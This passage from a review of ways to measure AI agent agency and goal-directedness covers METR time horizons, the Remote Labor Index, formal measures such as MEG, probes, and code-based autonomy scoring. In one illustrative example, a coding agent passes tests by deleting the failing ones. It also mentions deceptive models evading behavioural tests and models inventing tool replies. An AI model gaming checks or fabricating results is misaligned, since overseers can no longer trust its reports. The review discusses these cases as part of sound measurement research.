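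### Whether breadth and impact belong inside agency

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count generality and efficacy (a system's power to change its surroundings) as parts of agency. They concede that not every definition they surveyed explicitly includes generality. They use it mainly for regulation, because a specialised agent is unlikely to cause trouble in several sectors at once, while a general one may carry problems from one sector to another. This is a good reason to record generality, but a regulator could just as well record it separately from agency.

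Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a stronger case for efficacy, because a system that cannot affect anything is hard to call an agent. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Most people would agree that the second has more agency. But efficacy also depends on the size of the effect. If the trading limit rises from $10,000 to $10 million, the agent's efficacy rises, even if it makes the same decisions in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also note that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users sharply increases its efficacy. On their definition, then, a system's agency can rise because its use has spread.

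Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's choice, entirely separate from the agent's ability. In their view, even a mediocre agent can have high autonomy if its tasks are simple and well defined.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) borrow Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and add a separate axis for agency. They define agency more narrowly than most, as what a system can perceive and affect through its tools and data. At agency level 1, a system only reasons over text that someone supplies. At level 2 it has safe local tools, and at level 3 it can read outside sources such as a database of court cases. Level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, like draft records, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo, like payments or final submissions. An extra tool counts toward agency only if it lets the system do something new in the task at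 hand.

Safin and Balta, writing about regulated settings such as public offices, rate autonomy and agency separately, and two of their examples show why. A "supertool" can update official records or send formal notices, but only when an official triggers each step (autonomy level 1, agency level 5). An "autonomous monitor" scans new legislation and writes briefings all day without anyone's involvement, but cannot alter any official record (autonomy level 5, agency level 3). If an office replaced its supertools with monitors, the average of the two levels would rise from 3 to 4, and someone who saw only the average would miss that the office's systems could no longer change official records.

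The online shop's returns bot, which issues refunds of up to $50 by itself, may reach level 5 on Safin and Balta's agency axis because its refunds are payments. It also has high autonomy. Those ratings would put it near the corner they reserve for "transformative" agents, where they see the highest barriers to deployment, even though the bot barely plans and handles small sums. Their agency axis measures how hard an action is to reverse but not how much is at stake.

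The definitions respond differently to the same events:

| What changes during the year | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues | Safin and Balta |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model becomes competent in more fields | Generality rises | No change | No change |
| The product stops asking before each action | Autonomy rises | Autonomy rises | Autonomy rises |
| The agent gains permission to make payments | Efficacy may rise | No change | Agency rises |
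| A service with hundreds of millions of users adopts the agent | Efficacy rises | No change | No change |

Agency as Feng and colleagues define it could therefore stay flat through a year of great technical progress, then jump on the day a company changed a default setting. Agency as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it would rise for most of that year.

Safin and Balta also argue that the properties will tend to move together in practice even if they are separate in principle. When an agent works with little human involvement, people catch fewer of its mistakes, so an organisation has to restrict its tools to what the model can handle reliably. With a more reliable model, the organisation could reduce human involvement and allow more tools. Safin and Balta illustrate this with curves of equal "operational viability", which is close to practicality, but the curves are a sketch not based on data.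 If they are right, agency and practicality will be correlated across most real products. A combined score would then seem harmless in ordinary years but mislead when the two diverge, for instance after an accident leads companies to restrict a system that works better than before.

### An index that rises while agency stays the same

Suppose a company uses an agent to process staff expense claims. Each claim takes ten steps, from reading the receipt to issuing the payment. The agent does six of the steps and a clerk does four, so the company scores the agent's agency at 60 out of 100. The agent gets 50% of claims right, so it scores 50 for practicality. It can handle four of the company's twenty kinds of claim, so it scores 20 for generality. The company averages the three scores into an "agentic AI index" of about 43.

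A year later the company has switched to a better model. The agent still takes the same six steps, but it gets 90% of claims right and can handle twelve kinds of claim.

| | Agency | Practicality | Generality | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 60 | 50 | 20 | 43 |
| Better model, same division of work | 60 | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Better model, clerk takes back three steps | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

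The index has risen by 27 points with no change in agency. The mismatch is worse in the last row, where the company's auditors have become nervous and made the clerk take back three of the agent's six steps. Agency has halved, but the index is still 17 points above where it started. Giving agency half the total weight doesn't fix this, because the index would still rise from 47.5 to 52.5 over the same period.

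The company could avoid the problem by publishing separate scores for agency, practicality and generality. Outsiders usually can't separate the three, because all of them affect the best-known public test results for AI agents.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete, using the time a skilled person needs as a proxy for difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly says that the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone, though people often read it that way.

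To measure it, METR assembled over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two. METR then gives a model tools and runs it six times on each task. It checks the results for cheating and fits a curve to predict the chance of success from the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

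P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

The steepness matters a lot for practicality. METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* puts the same model's 80% horizon at only 27 minutes. Those two points imply a k of about 0.58, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. Extending the same curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. The curve shouldn't be trusted that far out, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. But a buyer who needs near-perfect reliability learns little from the 50% figure.

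A model's reliability can also vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks fell in which group could get reliable work from it even though its success rate across the whole set was well below METR's 80% threshold.

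The horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. By the time METR tested Claude Opus 4.6, the test was running out of hard tasks. The model solved some of the most difficult ones, so METR had trouble setting an upper limit on its ability, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

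In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

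Figures from inside AI companies give a better idea of practicality. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam finds that the 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long.

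Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam notes that someone who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast, but even the full factor of ten leaves a three- to fourfold gap. METR's tasks are also tidier than real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a computer can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of resources. The list is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work. But Witkin goes too far in concluding that it is hard to say whether the benchmark shows anything of substance, since a model that fails well-specified tasks is unlikely to do better on vague ones.

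An agent can be practical despite a low success rate. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. The researchers evidently get a lot of value from agents that fail on half of these tasks when left alone, perhaps because a person can correct or finish the agent's work.

The time horizon bears mainly on one dimension of agency, the complexity of a system's goals. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that the length of the tasks a system can reliably perform, compared with human effort, could serve as a proxy for that complexity. METR's rules help because they count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which anyone could split up, as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but count a long debugging job in full because each repair reveals the next problem. The proxy is still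 imprecise. METR finds that agents usually take fewer actions than people and often write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages, so a better model could have a longer horizon and take fewer steps.

METR's time horizon does not measure changes in autonomy, because METR holds autonomy fixed. In every run, the agent works without a user until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. If companies began requiring their agents to ask permission before each edit, the measured horizon would stay the same.

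### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to test agents on freelance projects that someone had paid for. The score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

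This is much closer to practicality than the time horizon is, because the standard is work a client had bought rather than a test a computer can mark. But it leaves out what the client would spend on using the agent. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, running an agent on it costs $20, and checking the result costs $50. The client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if the result isn't good enough. At a success rate of 2.5%, the average project costs $70 plus 97.5% of $500, or about $558, which is more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, the average falls to about $364. The agent saves money above a success rate of 14%, which Claude Fable 5.2 easily exceeds. But if checking took an expert half a day and cost $250, the average would be about $564 even at 41.3%, and hiring the freelancer directly would be cheaper.

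The index also reflects generality, since an agent that learns a new kind of freelance work will complete more of the projects. A higher percentage alone doesn't show whether an agent has learned new kinds of work or become more reliable at work it could already do. Two agents could both score 40%, one by completing nearly all the projects in a few fields and the other by completing some in every field. A client hiring for one kind of job would have good reason to prefer one over the other.

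The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is some evidence about agency. Finishing a whole project usually takes many steps that depend on each other, so agents have very likely become better at pursuing complex goals. The rise isn't evidence that people give agents more autonomy, because the test gives the agent the whole project, whether or not a real client would. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent did the work, so an agent that produces a good design after 20 tool calls earns the same credit as one that needs 400. A failed project counts as zero whether the agent tried one approach after another for hours or stopped after a minute, so the index cannot distinguish an agent that pursued the goal but lacked the skill to reach it from one that hardly pursued it.

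## Formal definitions of goal pursuit, and experiments that apply them

To distinguish a system that tried hard and failed from one that made a half-hearted attempt, researchers need a definition of goal pursuit based on more than success. They use the term goal-directedness for how well the pursuit of some goal explains what a system does. Most formal definitions build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour.

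### The intentional stance

Dennett described several ways of predicting what a system will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the laws of physics and the system's construction. Taking the intentional stance means treating the system "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires. On this view, a system is an agent to the extent that treating it as one predicts its behavior well, so we can call it an agent without settling whether it really wants anything.

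*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. The first is a falling stone. Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because "start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The third is a game-playing computer, such as the neural network that proposes moves in AlphaGo. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. This holds even when the network picks moves without searching ahead, so describing a system in terms of its goals (Dennett's "intentional stance") can be useful even if the system does no planning.

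### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links each situation to an action, and an agent by a goal, together with the assumption that it usually takes the best action for that goal. An observer watches what the system does, starts with even odds, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

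Here A is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals it might have. D is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules it might follow.

The method was tested on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent headed for one balloon, with occasional mistakes. Each possible device chose its next move based only on its last move and what was directly in front of it. The method classified a triangle that went straight to a balloon as an agent, at odds of about 900 to 1, and one that ran in circles as a device, at odds of more than 100 million to 1. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

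Another triangle headed for one balloon, then turned back and went to a different one. An observer who allowed for agents that switch goals would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent, while one who assumed that every agent keeps a single goal would find that the device explanation fitted the same moves better. Orseau and colleagues accept this result and call the probability that something is an agent subjective, since it depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge.

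### A causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying agents by asking what a system would do if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to criticise Orseau and colleagues' method, since someone who considers only what the rock does might conclude that it has the goal of stopping the water.

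Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square 10% of the time. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75% of the time, trying to go right succeeds only 30% of the time, and trying to go left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to left is behaving like an agent, while one that keeps trying to go right is not, even though both did equally well on the original ice.

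The same kind of experiment can show what the mouse's goal is. Suppose a researcher fixes whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals in a system, but the proof needs strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the researcher can change how any part of the system's world works.

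By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would work this way, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to programs that learn by trial and error. Once training stops and the program's behaviour is fixed, the program generally isn't an agent, though the training process is.

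Language models are harder to classify because they can respond to new information without further training. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing online for the Causal Incentives Working Group, point out that people can teach a model things in a prompt. For example, a coding agent might run a program's tests less often after a programmer mentions that the tests now take an hour. The group treats adaptation as a matter of degree and suggests measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and how many kinds of change it can handle.

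### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal test gives only a yes or a no, and its answer can depend on how a researcher draws up the model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, show that one can describe the same mouse in two equivalent ways, and that Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent in only one of them. They return to Dennett's criterion of prediction and put it on a continuous scale. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement in predicting a system's choices that comes from assuming it pursues a certain goal, compared with guessing at random:

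MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

- U is the goal, in the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.
- π is the system's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action in each situation.
- D is a decision, and Σ_D adds up the results for all the decisions.
- Pa_D stands for the things that directly influence the decision, such as the smell of the cheese.
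- dom(D) is the set of options and |dom(D)| is how many there are, so 1 / |dom(D)| is the probability that a random guess gives to each option.
- π′ is a prediction of how a system with goal U would behave. There is one candidate for each level of success the system could have. Each candidate is as random as it can be while still reaching that level, which is where "maximum entropy" comes from. It therefore assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence.
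- E_π takes the average over what the system actually does, and "max" keeps the candidate that predicts this best.

Suppose a mouse can smell whether the cheese is to its left or its right. Both are equally likely, and there is no ice. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the best prediction gives it an 80% chance of doing so. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, the average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.72. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of one half, whose logarithm is −1. The difference is about 0.28 bits.

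| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | MEG in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 50% (random) | 0 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 1 |

The score falls quickly as mistakes become more common. It rises again at the bottom of the table because a mouse that always avoids the cheese is as predictable from the goal as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a negative score, but they keep it positive for simplicity.

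MEG also distinguishes pursuing a goal from being predictable. A mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it finds the cheese only half the time. Knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict which way the mouse will turn, so the mouse scores zero for the goal of getting cheese.

MEG scores for different tasks are hard to compare, because each decision adds to the total. A mouse that makes ten choices between two options perfectly scores 10 bits, while one that makes 100 such choices and gets 80% of them right scores about 28. Dividing by the number of decisions would help, but a perfect choice among four options would still score 2 bits, twice as much as a perfect choice between two. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as how much evidence there is that a system pursues a goal, and longer or more complicated tasks allow more evidence to build up.

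A program's MEG score also depends on how difficult its task is. One experiment used a simulated grid where a program had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it off course. When the goal was enlarged from one square to three, the score of a program that played perfectly fell from 37.8 to 16.8. More ways of playing now succeeded, so success was weaker evidence that the program was aiming for the goal. By the same logic, a coding agent would appear less goal-directed if its users began giving it easier jobs, even if it did them all perfectly.

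A researcher who doesn't know a system's goal can search through many possible utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. In the grid experiment, the resulting score stayed between about 32 and 35 however large the goal was, because the program always headed for the nearest goal squares, and the search could identify those squares as its goal. But the search needs limits. If the possible goals include taking particular actions, any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its goal can be described as doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. The score may also be misleadingly low if the search leaves out the system's real goal.

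### Do language models use the skills they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness differently, as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They object that earlier measures mix up willingness with ability, so their score compares what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

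GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model uses its relevant skills fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In one of their tasks, the model is given three, four or five blocks and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10%. Averaging four measurements halves this error. Everitt and colleagues also tested how well the model can measure by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They then ran 10,000 simulations, each time adding errors like the model's to the true block heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of the resulting towers shows what the model could achieve if it measured as carefully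 as it did with the single block.

For example, two random blocks make a tower 15 cm tall on average. If the simulations give an average of 16.8 cm and the model's real towers average 16.2 cm, its score is 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. A model that measures less accurately might build shorter towers and still score 1.

In another task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A harder version also required it to stack the blocks one move at a time, while the software sometimes replaced its move with a random one or showed it an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task required all of this and measuring as well. The researchers tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on every task for each number of blocks.

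Most models did not make full use of their skills. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure each several times, but didn't. Its towers were not the best possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

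The goal-directedness scores differed from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at stacking blocks when that was all they had to do, but no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they got lower scores. The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks, and similarly in a test of persistence, in which a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, at least when the tasks all involve blocks.

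Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its skills allowed.

A low score may reflect habits a model learned in training rather than a lack of goals. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with those habits may stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare such a model to a person who weighs a task against the effort it takes. Their score therefore measures how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions, relative to whatever else its training has taught it to do. This interpretation also depends on the model understanding how the parts of the task fit together. Judging by the logs, the models usually did, though in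 some tasks the researchers had to hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best.

The researchers left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these models often made up the software's replies instead of waiting for them. The method could be applied to newer models, but the 2025 scores provide little evidence about them.

### Comparing a model's actions with its own map

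*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model saw a maze as a grid of text characters and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from completely open to full of walls.

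About 87% of the model's moves were the best available, ranging from 100% in open grids to 67% in the most complicated mazes. Rotating a maze, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having.

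They then asked whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it "believed" about the maze. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probes reconstructed a rough map of the maze. On average, they placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but they were poor at locating walls.

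On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This distinction is helpful because a success rate can't make it, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage suggests. An inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the reconstructed maps also explained the model's moves slightly less well than the real mazes did (82.5% against 87%). The maps did better when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, but partly because more moves then counted as correct.

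It is also unclear whether the model uses the information that the probes found. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a maze where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing activations in a single layer at the places where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

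### Reading agency from a model's internals

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose using probes to measure agency, which they divide into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking for guidance) and goal persistence (how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles). Researchers would train a probe for each property on the model's activations during suitable multi-step tasks. A second set of probes would supply "agency sliders" that raise or lower each property by adding a calculated adjustment to the activations while the model runs.

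Boddy and Joseph hope regulators could then limit agency in sensitive fields and insurers could charge more for more agentic systems. They also expect probes to be harder to fool than behavioural tests, because a deceptive model may control what it writes more easily than its internal activations.

The probes and sliders for agency were untested when the proposal was published, and the proposal states that the approach still needs validation across different fields and kinds of agent. Its evidence comes from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which used similar probes to detect and change a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social class. It is not yet known whether a model represents its own persistence in a similar way.

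Arghal and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt Boddy and Joseph's proposal. Boddy and Joseph want to use linear probes, the simplest kind, but in 11 by 11 mazes these identified only 39% of squares correctly, compared with 76% for more complex probes. The model's moves were also difficult to change, which suggests that the sliders may not work well. But a map of a maze is very different from a general tendency to work independently, so neither result rules the proposal out.

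Even if the probes worked, they would measure only the model, so a probe for independent operation could miss differences in autonomy that come from a product's permission settings.

### Agency depends on the frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency makes sense without a frame of reference, meaning a set of choices that the observer makes first. They start from a common definition, on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. Then they argue that each of these conditions depends on a choice:

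- The observer has to decide where the system ends. A person using a stick may or may not include the stick.
- Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model.
- Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so the observer needs a rule for which goals count as meaningful.
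- A program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting. If adapting means changing the way it responds, it isn't.

The experiments above contain similar cases. The thermostat counts as an agent when Kenton and colleagues include its designers, and the triangle that changed direction counts as a device when the observer rules out changes of goal.

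The choice of frame can reverse the result of a comparison between AI systems. Suppose one coding agent gets a program's tests to pass in 95% of jobs, but in half of those jobs it does so by deleting the tests that fail. Another gets the tests to pass in 80% of jobs, always by repairing the program. The first agent's behaviour better fits the goal of making the tests pass, while the second's better fits the goal of producing a working program. The choice of boundary can also change how many agents are counted. When a coding agent splits a job among ten copies of itself, an observer could count one agent or eleven, and a company that changed its way of counting could report a jump in the number of agents.

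Comparisons are still possible. A train's speed also depends on the frame of reference, since it differs for someone on the platform and someone on another train. Physicists have formulas for converting speeds between frames, but Abel and colleagues have none for agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of the main claim to later work. Until someone works out such conversions, comparisons between systems or between years are only safe if the researcher states the frame and keeps it the same throughout.

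Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a large margin, and many matches would fit both goals equally well. They think probes have this problem too, since a probe also has to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific one.

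Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that the formal methods can work for several agents at once. If two mice compete for the same cheese and one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other is likely to do, and the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious problem for measuring agents that work alongside people and other agents. Their point about specific goals is less damaging, because many practical questions don't need that much precision. A company that wants to know whether its coding agent tries to repair programs can set that as the goal and ignore finer distinctions. They are right that the result would describe how well a particular model of the agent fits, but it can still be useful if everyone uses the same model.

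### Why these measures don't track everyday use

The experiments used grids and simulated piles of blocks, where researchers knew the goal and controlled everything the system could do. Researchers rarely have that knowledge or control when AI agents are in ordinary use.

| Method | What the researcher needs | Access to the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Lists of possible goals and rules, and a model of the surroundings | No |
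| Kenton and colleagues | The ability to change what actions do, and a way for the system to find out | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A goal or a range of goals, and the ability to try other policies in the same surroundings | No |
| Everitt and colleagues | A goal, and a task whose parts the researcher can test separately | No |
| Arghal and colleagues | A goal, and complete knowledge of the surroundings | Yes |
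| Boddy and Joseph | Example tasks for training each probe | Yes |

A user might ask a coding agent to make a website look better, reject the first design, and then decide to fix a payment problem instead. The goal was vague, and it changed halfway through. MEG requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had done something else, but the company's records cover only what it did. To apply Everitt and colleagues' method, the company would have to break the job into parts and test the agent on each part many times. It could do this for a few selected jobs, but hardly for millions of sessions.

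Probes would be easier to use on a large scale, because a company could run them automatically while its model works, without knowing each user's goal. But they are the least tested of these methods, and outsiders can't use them on models whose internals are private.

A research group could still give every new model the same block-building tasks and publish the scores each year. The scores would show whether models are becoming more inclined to use their abilities, much as METR's time horizon tracks how difficult a task models can complete. They wouldn't measure how many people use the models as agents, or how often users let them act without asking.

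## Inspecting code and documents to grade agents

The formal measures need a controlled test and many repeated runs. Reading the code that runs an agent, or the documents its developers have written about it, takes much less work. One team can cover dozens of systems this way because nobody has to run the agents, but the team learns only what the developers built or chose to publish.

### Scoring the code around the model

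Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, score an agent's orchestration code, the software that runs the loop between the language model and its tools. They grade impact, meaning the consequences of what the system can do, and oversight, meaning how far developers and users can monitor and direct it. Impact has two attributes and oversight has three:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
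|---|---|---|---|
| Impact: actions | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Impact: environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Cannot directly alter the machine it runs on | Access to the internet and to the machine it runs on |
| Oversight: orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on the number of rounds | Flexible, with no limit |
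| Oversight: human in the loop | Always consults a person | Consults a person about when to stop | Never consults a person |
| Oversight: observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

They worked out these levels for AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. Many of the levels correspond to a single setting that a reviewer can look up. For example, `human_input_mode` can be ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER, which match the three levels of human involvement. Another setting determines whether code runs in a Docker container, an isolated environment that keeps a program from directly changing the rest of the computer.

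Suppose the online shop had used AutoGen to build its returns bot, which refunds up to $50 without asking anyone. The bot has one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds, so it gets the middle level for actions. It also gets middle levels for running in a container with internet access, stopping after at most ten replies and keeping logs. Its `human_input_mode` is NEVER, so it gets the highest level for human involvement. If the shop changed that setting to ALWAYS, the bot would drop to the lowest level for human involvement, and a reviewer could spot the change in seconds.

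The shop could also raise the refund limit from $50 to $5,000 without changing any score, because the levels for actions distinguish specific tools from the freedom to run any code, but not a harmless tool from a costly one. The scores also might not reflect the staff who handle larger claims, because the bot's setting is still NEVER if it passes claims to them through a tool.

### Ten applications built on AutoGen

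Three researchers tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen and agreed on final scores. The table gives the number of applications at each level and Fleiss' kappa, which measures how well the researchers' separate ratings matched. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
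| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Two of the applications, Letta and Langflow, reached the highest level on everything except observability. GraphRag_Ollama, which answers questions about a body of data, never got above the middle level.

Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. They attribute the low kappa for actions, 0.30, to developers who write their own tools or add other frameworks, which a reviewer has to trace. But this kappa probably overstates the disagreement. When eight applications out of ten belong at the same level, two raters scoring at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, so a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to agreement on about 78% of ratings. The same calculation gives about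 80% for orchestration, where the scores are more spread out. The bigger problem with the actions scale is that nearly every application is at the top, so the scale barely distinguishes between them.

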